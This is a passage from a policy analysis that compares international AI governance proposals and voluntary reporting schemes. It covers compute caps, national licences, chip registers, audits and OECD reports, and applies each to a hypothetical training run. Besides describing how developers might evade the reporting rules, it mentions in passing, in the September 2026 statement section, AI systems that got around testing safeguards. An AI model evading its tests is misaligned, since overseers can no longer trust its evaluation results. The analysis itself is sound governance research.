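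The compute cap draft would make states regulate training above 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in less than a day. Developers would have to show that they follow national safeguards, which could include outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. But the draft has no standard report on a training run and sets neither a size nor a deadline for chip declarations, so a government could sign it and report almost nothing for some time. The draft also bans possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP, so companies would have to withdraw products that the MIRI draft lets them keep.

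Under the earlier draft, developers themselves would have to share evidence of dangerous AI development, what they learn about dangerous abilities, and suspected violations, a good idea that the later drafts dropped. The MIRI draft provides for collecting code and data and has the technical body run its own tests, but it never requires a developer to report what its staff have noticed. A supervisor would want to hear about an alarming test result from the developer before discovering it independently.

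### The case for such strict terms

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the amount of computing instead, and set that limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous.

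The MIRI draft also calls for a halt before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards a supervisor would have to control every use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. The draft says that, as of August 2025, existing models weren't obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, so the draft's permission to keep running old models now looks like a weak point.

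The draft agreement controls research because advances in AI design reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The drafters cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP could produce what takes 10^24 today. The threshold for the ban would then have to drop almost to the level where reporting now begins. Some advances bring faster reductions. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

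The agreement insists on finding existing chips for a similar reason. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but a large hidden stock would be dangerous even if it were a small share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If that is even roughly right, a register that covered only new chips would miss enough hardware for a project like the running example.

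### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept the agreement. MIRI argues that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a wave of public support could change governments' minds quickly. It also proposes a gradual route, in which the two countries would first track chips at home, then tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centres. They would also tell each other about large training runs in advance, and binding limits would come later.

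The gradual route is a reasonable answer to the charge that the plan is all or nothing, and its early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But it fits badly with the drafters' argument that delay lets chips spread and methods improve. If the gradual route takes ten years, the proposed thresholds will be far too high by then.

The research controls are difficult to apply because it is hard to predict which research will advance AI in general. A drug company that learns to train its protein model with a tenth of the computing may have found a way to train chatbots with less computing too. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body's research division, which can change which research is restricted, and companies and governments would press it to decide in their favour. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits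 on computing alone can't work for long. They hope that the harm outside AI will be negligible.

The MIRI draft agreement accepts that a government could abuse a system for tracking researchers and centralising chips. It argues that superintelligence would carry a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled it might gain power that nobody could challenge. That argument may be right, but it persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely. The draft's suggestions of narrow legal powers and public transparency are more useful to a sceptic, though it gives little detail on either.

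Scher and colleagues say the agreement depends on Washington and Beijing because the United States and China lead in AI. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries without others would gain perhaps two years. A small council can also act faster than a large one, and it can admit new members.

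These estimates show why the United States and China both have to take part, but they don't justify letting either one block the whole system. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The book version is better on this point because a majority of fifteen members decides.

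The draft agreement relies on each government's own intelligence services to fill the gap, and on the threat of sanctions or, as a last resort, military action against illegal projects. A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing that or forcing the other to.

### The running example

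The running example uses 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 410 times the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Its cluster computes at 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the run would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP after three and a half minutes and the ban threshold after just under six hours. The developer would have no report to file, because no inspector could approve a run of this size unless the technical body had granted a special exemption.

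A legal project on the same chips would have to end within those six hours. The developer would submit its code, data and FLOP estimate, then wait for American and Chinese signatures. Approval might take far longer than the training.

The developer could keep selling access to a model it had finished before the agreement took effect. Further training would be legal only up to 10^23 FLOP, or about 35 minutes on the full cluster. If the training run was still going on the day the agreement took effect, the government would have to report and halt it.

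The chips would remain legal, but they would account for most of the reporting. Together they equal about 121,000 H100s, roughly 7,600 times the threshold for the chip rules, so the data centre would come under monitoring on the first day of the draft's schedule. The host country would have to register all 120,000 chips, even if the leasing company that owns them and knows their serial numbers is based abroad. The host country's law would therefore have to require the cloud provider to get the list of serial numbers from the leasing company before accepting the chips. The cloud provider would also have to admit inspectors and might have to declare what its customers compute. The leasing company couldn't move, sell or scrap a chip without involving the technical body.

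## Proposals that keep national regulators and add an international agency

Under the MIRI draft, the developer in the running example would have to give up its project. Other proposals would let it go ahead under its own country's laws, and an international agency would check that the country has those laws and enforces them. Most of the drafters expect the national rules to come first, which seems sensible because a government can start licensing developers before other countries sign a treaty.

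### Three licences from a national regulator

Britain, the United States and several other countries have founded AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models, mostly with the companies' voluntary cooperation. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes turning these institutes into regulators. Its short brief for politicians, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would have them issue three kinds of licence.

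A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Its application would contain a detailed plan for reducing the model's risks, including how to shut the model down if the risks became unacceptable. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence. In the American version of the brief, ControlAI would require these applicants to declare the product's purpose and intended sector. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

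The compute threshold is low. A hundred of the chips in the running example reach 10^17 FLOP/s at peak speed, and at 40% utilisation they would need almost eight years to train a model of 10^25 FLOP. Most of the data centres with a compute licence could therefore never host a licensed training run on their own. One reason to include them is that a developer might spread one run over many small providers. The regulator would notice this only if it collected and compared the providers' customer records, but ControlAI doesn't specify whether providers must file those records or just keep them.

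The application licence would probably generate the most paperwork, because thousands of companies build products on a few models. Automatic approval would have to work for nearly all of those companies.

Applicants would need each licence before starting the activity it covers. ControlAI also wants oversight during and after development, but sets no timetable for progress reports and no deadline for the regulator's decision. A developer that broke the rules could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal charges. A safety board inside the regulator could order a model or application to be shut down.

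Some prohibitions would apply even below the thresholds, including a ban on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. Since AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, this ban would immediately stop much of their ordinary work. When a reader raised a similar worry about *A Narrow Path*, the longer plan behind the brief, its drafters replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by humans. This exempts ordinary software but doesn't help AI companies much, because every large language model is a found system.

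Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 draft for a compute cap, published *A Narrow Path* with three colleagues in 2024. In its first stage, countries pass national measures intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second stage adds international institutions, including a commission above the national regulators, to keep rivalry between governments from undermining the system. ControlAI's briefs don't require regulators to forward licence applications to anyone abroad. The treaty creating the commission would have to add that requirement, or the commission would depend on what regulators chose to share.

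### Counting computation and reporting it twice

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on computing of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. An international agency would oversee them. Below the caps, firms would mainly have to report the computing they use to train and operate a model. The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets the reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Firms would start with quarterly good-faith estimates, and eventually each model output would carry cryptographic proof of the computing behind it.

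The essay's *Appendixes* explain how the reports would reach an international body. The United States would first require companies to register training runs that they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP. The "custodian" of the hardware would report the total computation on its chips to an American agency. Aguirre doesn't define the custodian, but in the running example it would presumably be the cloud provider, not the leasing company.

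The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the IAEA. Custodians would report their figures to both their home country's agency and a new office within the international agency. In the last stage, the hardware would report its own use to the custodian and the international office at the same time. This would require chips that can measure their own use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no such metering reliable enough for governance.

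Filing each report with both the government and the international office addresses the main weakness of the indirect route, in which the government decides what to forward. A government couldn't quietly hold back a report, because the international office would already have its own copy. But if the government and the custodian agreed on a false figure, both copies would contain it, and reports from the hardware would be the only independent check.

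A compute threshold normally applies to the computation in one training run. Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to the finished model. An accountant would work backwards from the model through every computation that could have changed it, including preparing the data. If another AI model wrote some of that data, the computation that went into that model would count too. The accountant would keep tracing back in this way until reaching material that a human had significantly changed.

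Suppose the developer in the running example trains its model with 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a particular job) with another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 4.3 × 10^26. If it instead uses the model to train a much smaller one with only 10^24 FLOP, the small model would count as 4.11 × 10^26, because the computing used to train the larger model is added to its own. Otherwise, a developer could transfer much of a big model's ability into a small one that needs no report.

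Inherited compute can also put a model over the cap when each training run uses less than half of the permitted amount. If the developer uses its model to write training data for a successor of the same size, the successor counts as 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A third generation made the same way would count as 1.23 × 10^27 FLOP and exceed the cap.

Two of the exceptions look risky. It is unclear what counts as a significant human change, and a developer near the cap would be tempted to pay people to edit machine-written data just enough to reset the count. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people have judged and discarded. A developer could train ten models of 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best and report only that one. The custodian would report about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP for the same chips, and both reports would be correct. An official comparing them would need a list of the discarded runs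 to check whether they explained the difference or the developer was hiding a model.

A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would send data about its activity to a remote "governor", and its chips would stop without regular permission from the governor. Aguirre says the governor would not need access to the training data or the model, and that outsiders could confirm this by inspecting the software. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to high-end chips.

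Aguirre would also use liability law to encourage reporting. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous model would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless, and in the worst cases its executives could face criminal penalties. A developer could avoid this strict liability by supplying credible figures showing that its model's training compute and running speed were below a set limit. The limit would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training, and the running example is too big to qualify. This is a good idea for smaller developers because it gives them a reason to report even if no inspector would find them.

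### Certificates for countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making a country's access to the most advanced AI chips conditional on having a proper regulator. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards.

National requirements would become stricter over time. A developer would first have to notify its government before a training run above roughly 10^26 FLOP. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment with evidence about the model's expected abilities and dangers, the developer's information security and its testing plans. Eventually it might need approval before training, as companies do before launching a rocket. It would also have to share the results of its safety tests, and a regulator could later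 use them to decide whether to allow release.

Data centre operators would also have to tell the government about large facilities and big computing jobs for foreign customers. The largest data centres would later send auditors continuous, detailed and anonymised usage reports, which inspectors could check against the chips in the building. These measures are meant to find training runs that nobody had reported. The government could halt such a run and punish the developer, the data centre or both, depending on who was to blame. It could also stop a developer that refused to comply from accumulating chips.

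An International AI Agency would then develop common standards and check how countries apply them. At first, it could simply compare what companies publish with the regulations and with the findings of independent auditors. When a new model came out, for instance, it could check whether the developer had notified the government and shared its risk assessment. The agency would later add remote monitoring and perhaps, one day, visits to data centres. It would also help members benefit from AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

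A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's findings by barring member states from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any country whose rules and practice the agency had not found compliant. Belfield points out that the agreement needs only a few active members, because the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country couldn't evade it for long by stockpiling, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The register of chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last firm recorded as holding it would be responsible.

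Belfield concedes that the import ban would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to earn access. The ban also wouldn't stop a company in an uncertified country from renting chips in a certified one, which would have to be detected through the reports on foreign computing jobs.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Developers would report to their national regulator and get licences from it, and the organisation would audit the regulator. The scheme would cover only civilian AI.

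Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. Other governments impose the penalties. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. Ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that don't comply with shipping standards.

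Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues propose making these bans a condition of certification. Governments would normally prefer to leave treaty enforcement to others, but under this rule a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification.

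Banning products is more ambitious than banning chip exports, and it might work better against a country that makes its own chips, but it is also much harder to administer. A customs officer can see where a car comes from, but probably not whether the engineers who designed its brakes used an uncertified model. The ban would be easiest to apply to AI services, because customers buy them from a known company.

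### Audits and a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other recent proposals and proposes a treaty that would give the safety institutes more direct international power. A developer above a compute threshold would have to let auditors examine its model, its information security and its governance (how the company makes and supervises decisions about risk). An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable.

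The proposed treaty is "conditional" because AI development may continue until a risk triggers a pause. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) mentions loss of control over AI as one risk that could do so. The developer's main duty is to give auditors access, and this is harder to satisfy with a well-written form than a duty to file a plan.

The choice of threshold matters less for a project like the running example than for smaller ones. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds in other international proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The running example's cluster would pass the lowest in 21 seconds and the highest in about 58 hours, so its developer would face an audit under any of them. At the low end, auditors would have to deal with many university projects, as inspectors would under the MIRI draft.

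A bigger difficulty is that the evidence for a pause would come from tests of AI models, which are unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result a lot. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that such tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions perfectly and still be little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti proposes tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with access to the model get further than those without it.

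A power to pause training when risks are unacceptable seems to leave the institutes with the burden of showing danger, which would take time while training continued. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted the compute cap, would instead require developers to supply evidence of safety. With today's tests, this choice could decide most cases, because an unclear result lets the developer continue unless the developer has to show safety. If the burden stays with the institutes, I expect them to use the power rarely.

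A pause order would also have to be enforceable under national law. If the network voted to stop a developer over the objections of the institute in the developer's own country, the government there would have to use its police or courts against one of its most valuable companies because a foreign majority had voted for it.

### Should the agency supervise firms or states?

Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, while the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would audit governments. Belfield correctly treats this as a difference of degree, but in practice it affects who would read a developer's files.

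The best argument for having an international agency supervise states rather than developers is that it protects developers' secrets. If only the home regulator deals with the developer, no foreign official learns how its models work. Trager and colleagues worry that governments could use an international monitoring body to obtain leading laboratories' technology. They also think national regulators could respond faster to violations. Judging by past disputes over inspections, the politics would probably be easier too. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

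A drawback of certificates is that withdrawing one punishes a whole country. If one of a country's five AI developers conceals a training run, the regulator should punish that firm, and if it does, the country can keep its certificate. But if the regulator ignores the violation, the agency must either do nothing or cut off chips to the whole country, including the four honest developers and all their customers. It would be under great pressure to do nothing, so the threat is less believable than a penalty for one firm, which is easier to impose.

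The case for reporting to an international body is stronger for some reports than others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on criteria that include whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could move to a laxer country. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation in supervising cloud and other compute providers, testing models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits in managing the distribution of chips. These findings favour sending the cloud provider's usage reports to an international body before the chip owner's register. They don't rule out Belfield's chip agreement, which uses chips mainly as leverage over governments.

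An agency could also verify some of what states report. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, evaluates whether national authorities enforce their rules in practice. An AI agency could similarly pick a few data centres at random and check whether the regulator's files on them are correct. Trager and colleagues would let their organisation monitor firms directly for countries that want help, which would suit small countries with few experts. A government that was protecting a developer would not ask for this help, so the random checks would have to be compulsory.

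### Regulators that can't say no

All these designs assume that a national regulator can stand up to its country's leading AI company. ControlAI explicitly requires regulators to be independent, and critics have objected that China's political system doesn't allow this. Chinese regulators belong to a state led by the Communist Party and enforce rules in line with its priorities. If the leadership decided a laboratory was vital to the nation, a regulator would find it very hard to refuse it a licence.

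Chinese local officials could also delay an inspection or help a company prepare for it, because they have strong reasons to attract investment and raise growth, and a successful AI company brings both. In the years after 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting air pollution and disabling monitors. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

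Under ControlAI's licences, a failure of this kind might look harmless on paper. The developer in the running example would apply for a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a friendly local office would confirm that figure. The figure would be false, because the data centre would actually work on the model for 100 days. The national regulator would still have a complete file, and the commission above it would have a certified copy of the figure.

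One reply is that a regulator can be competent and open to checking without being independent. China's civil nuclear industry is the usual example. Both bodies that oversee it sit inside Party-led ministries, yet they work with IAEA inspectors, and the industry has a good reputation for safety. An AI treaty could likewise require access for outside inspectors instead of independence. The pollution case also supports this, because inspectors from outside the province succeeded where local ones had failed.

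The nuclear comparison is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil plants to offer for IAEA inspection. An AI agency that could visit only the data centres China offered would miss the ones it most needed to inspect. Central inspectors help against concealment by local officials, but not by the central government itself.

Britain and the United States have this problem too. In ControlAI's British version, the regulator would sit under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. In the American version, the president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Neither party could hold much more than half the seats, and terms would be staggered so that no president could replace everyone at once. These protections are useful, but a government determined to beat a rival in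 AI could probably find enough lenient commissioners in both parties. The case for letting an international agency check some firms itself therefore applies to the United States and Britain as well as China.

The agency's founders would also have to decide whether to include China. Belfield thinks an agency of the United States and its allies is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to found and the chip ban easier to agree on. But one of the two leading AI powers would then report nothing, and the threat of losing imported chips would weaken as China learned to make its own. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off, whereas the chip agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. That could give China a reason to seek certification, but only if it believed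 that certification depended on its AI rules and not on its relations with the United States.

### What the three firms would file

The running example uses 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP for training, which is 41 times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and roughly four times Belfield's threshold of about 10^26 FLOP. Its cluster is 1,200 times as fast as ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence.

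| Firm | ControlAI | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Applies for a training licence, with plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down | Gives notice before training, and later submits a risk assessment; reports its security measures and safety test results |
| Cloud provider | Obtains a compute licence, tracks the chips and identifies the developer | Reports the data centre, and the job if the developer is foreign; later sends auditors continuous usage reports |
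| Leasing company | Nothing, unless it also operates the data centre | Reports transfers of the 120,000 chips to a register |

Under ControlAI's rules, the leasing company could sell 20,000 of the chips after the run without telling the regulator. The cloud provider would notice the empty racks and have to update its own hardware records, but nobody would have to report where the chips went. Belfield's register would list the buyer, who would become responsible for the chips.

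The developer might eventually have fewer duties under Belfield's design, because Belfield intends the threshold to rise so that it still affects only a small number of the most advanced models. If it rose tenfold to 10^27 FLOP, the developer could train its model without notifying anyone. The cloud provider and the leasing company would still have to report, because their duties depend on the data centre and the chips.

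If the developer and the cloud provider are in different countries, the country with the data centre would need a certificate before it could import 120,000 advanced chips. The developer's country wouldn't need one, because the developer only rents the chips. The host government could still demand a risk assessment, since the training takes place on its territory, but it might first learn of the project from the cloud provider's report of a large computing job for a foreign customer.

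## Voluntary reports to the OECD and the 2026 calls for an oversight body

While the drafters were designing compulsory reports, some AI firms began filing voluntary ones with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. These reports are the closest thing to an international filing that AI firms make today, but they contain little that a supervisor would need. In the second half of 2026, governments repeatedly called for something stronger.

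### The questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. By the end of that year it had produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire to help the G7 find out which firms were following the code, and launched it in February 2025.

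The first version was the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | One thing a firm has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How it tests a model before moving it beyond development |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Whether it publishes the results of its safety tests |
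| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Labelling AI content | 2 | Whether it uses watermarks |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it pays for |
| Benefits to society | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy programmes |

The security questions are good. The developer in the running example would have to describe who can access its model's weights and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. But no question covers the amount of computing, the number of chips, the data centre's location or the cloud provider's name. The developer could answer every question truthfully without revealing that it had trained a model with 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or when. A supervisor therefore couldn't use the answers to find a training run or check another firm's report.

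The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a firm to answer every question, file at least once every 12 months and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the firm comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has given working links, but they don't check whether the answers are true.

The OECD's only sanction is to remove a firm from its list of participants, which it can do if the firm files late, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or behaves differently from what it reported. Nobody at the OECD verifies the answers, so the OECD would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a court case or an unhappy employee.

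The OECD publishes every report in full, and its instructions tell firms to leave out confidential data. Customers and researchers can use the published reports, but the reports omit much of what a supervisor would most want to know, such as an unfixed security weakness or the date of the next big training run. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, can collect an ink maker's exact chemical quantities because it doesn't publish them. The OECD may also ask a firm for non-public supporting information, but only does so occasionally.

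The OECD estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to fill in. That is very little work for a company that can afford 120,000 chips, and it suggests that the OECD doesn't expect much detail.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. The OECD (2026) says this version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems made by others), and is easier for small firms to complete. It also covers AI agents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) welcome its more structured questions, including some on systemic risks, in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI. But they point out that firms still don't have to report which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk.

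### Who has filed

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Google and Amazon filed in 2025, but Meta did not. No Chinese organisation filed in either year. Chinese developers don't seem to be eligible, because a firm must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or one of its AI partnerships, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles.

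The list also includes RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed twice. The OECD wants reports from organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much of the world's advanced AI development they cover.

Nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November 2026, although each had last filed more than a year earlier. The nine included Amazon and the Japanese company SoftBank, which were both among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, made the same pledge but had no report on the list. Governments are often late with their chemical declarations too, but unlike these reports, those declarations are required by law.

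The reports also appear slowly. Of the 35 from 2026, 31 have a publication date of 2 October, including Anthropic's report for the second quarter. Even if a firm used its report to disclose an alarming test result from April, other countries might not read about it until October.

### What the reports contain

The most thorough study of the reports is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked at AI companies. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. It would often be hard to compare how two companies test their models, because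 one had described its tests while the other had described its committees instead.

Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Firms described safety tests but rarely gave results or error rates, and most didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. The questionnaire's wording contributed to these problems, since many questions amounted to "does your organization do X?", which a firm can answer without explaining how it does X.

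Large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than small firms and relied on documents they had already published. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an extreme case. In 36 of its 39 answers, it refers readers at least partly to the company's website or other documents. Its answer on protecting model weights only names two sections of the site. The site may well have better information than most firms' reports, and it is reasonable not to rewrite everything for each new framework. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, so the report doesn't preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025, and a supervisor would need a dated copy of the text itself.

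The OECD's own analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, is more favourable. The OECD (2025) said when announcing it that firms increasingly saw the value of sharing information about how they manage risk, but that few outside the biggest used technical tools such as watermarks to show where content came from. These findings are compatible with the criticism, because a firm can value sharing information and still share very little that an outsider can test.

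Bogen and colleagues report that the OECD questionnaire can help a company work out who is responsible for what, find gaps in its policies and get its departments to agree on terms. A supervisor might want firms to do this before compulsory reporting starts, so that they have already looked for the information when the first compulsory reports are due. Yet fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire filed a report in the first round. Participating firms interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

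Firms have good reason to be selective when they choose what to disclose, because a company that admits to a risk can look worse than a competitor that says nothing. Saeri and colleagues checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks, and included the companies' OECD reports where they found them. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% didn't publicly acknowledge any of the risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. (OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample, because neither was listed on a stock exchange at the time.)

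Saeri and colleagues nevertheless see a hopeful precedent in climate reporting. Companies first chose what to publish about their emissions, then a common framework made the reports comparable, and finally some governments made reporting compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The OECD questionnaire could be an early stage of the same process. But the comparison works best for things that firms can count. A company can calculate its emissions largely from fuel and electricity bills, and the developer in the running example could calculate its FLOP from chip-hours in much the same way. No such calculation exists for how well a company manages risk, which is what the OECD's form covers. Adding a few questions about computing would probably do more to prepare for compulsory reporting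 than improving the wording of the existing ones.

### The September statement and the American refusal

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warn that the rapid development of frontier models, the most advanced at any given time, "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and mention AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore.

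The call described in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) asks AI companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body, which would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI capabilities passed agreed thresholds.

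The signatories commit only to considering a new body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) likewise describes a "possible" UN-backed institution. The companies' duties are firmer, but they concern testing and access. Only governments would share incident reports internationally, so developers would presumably report through their own governments. However, a body that checked compliance would need regular information, and the signatories would eventually have to agree on who supplies it.

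The absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India from the signatories matters more than the wording. Between them, the American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. The signatories have some power, because they could bar companies from selling untested models to their citizens, and Germany, Canada and Australia are valuable markets. That would give them a say over release, but not over a training run in Texas if the company kept the resulting model in-house.

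The same week, on 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected international regulation of AI, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also announced in the speech that the US government would call the technology "super intelligence" from then on, so he doesn't seem to reject regulation because he thinks AI is unimportant.

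The refusal blocks the indirect route for American firms for now. The United States can't join a treaty without its president, and without a treaty no American office would have a duty to forward companies' reports. A company could in principle still report directly, but it would have to volunteer and might worry about annoying its own government.

### What the companies have proposed

Some of the companies that would have to report have asked for international supervision. In 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an authority something like the IAEA. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing, and tracking computing and energy use would help it find them. OpenAI has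 since called for the United States to lead a global effort on AI standards, as Digital Journal reported.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an institute like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. Anthropic has also proposed a global AI body. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) describes the September statement as echoing that proposal.

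Neither OpenAI's essay nor Hassabis's suggestion specifies what a developer would have to file, or when. Supporting an inspectorate in principle is easier than negotiating which test results a company hands over and how soon. OpenAI's leaders did suggest that companies could start voluntarily with parts of what such an agency might one day require. For example, a company could add one sentence to its OECD report stating how much computing its largest model took to train. If several companies did so, it would be better evidence of their intentions than further statements of support.

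### The organisation in Shanghai and the European convention

China has its own candidate for an international AI body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

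China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That aim doesn't oblige any firm to report. Because the members are states, a Chinese developer would normally have to report only if Chinese law required it. The organisation would have even less power over an American developer, since the United States is not among the members that Stan lists.

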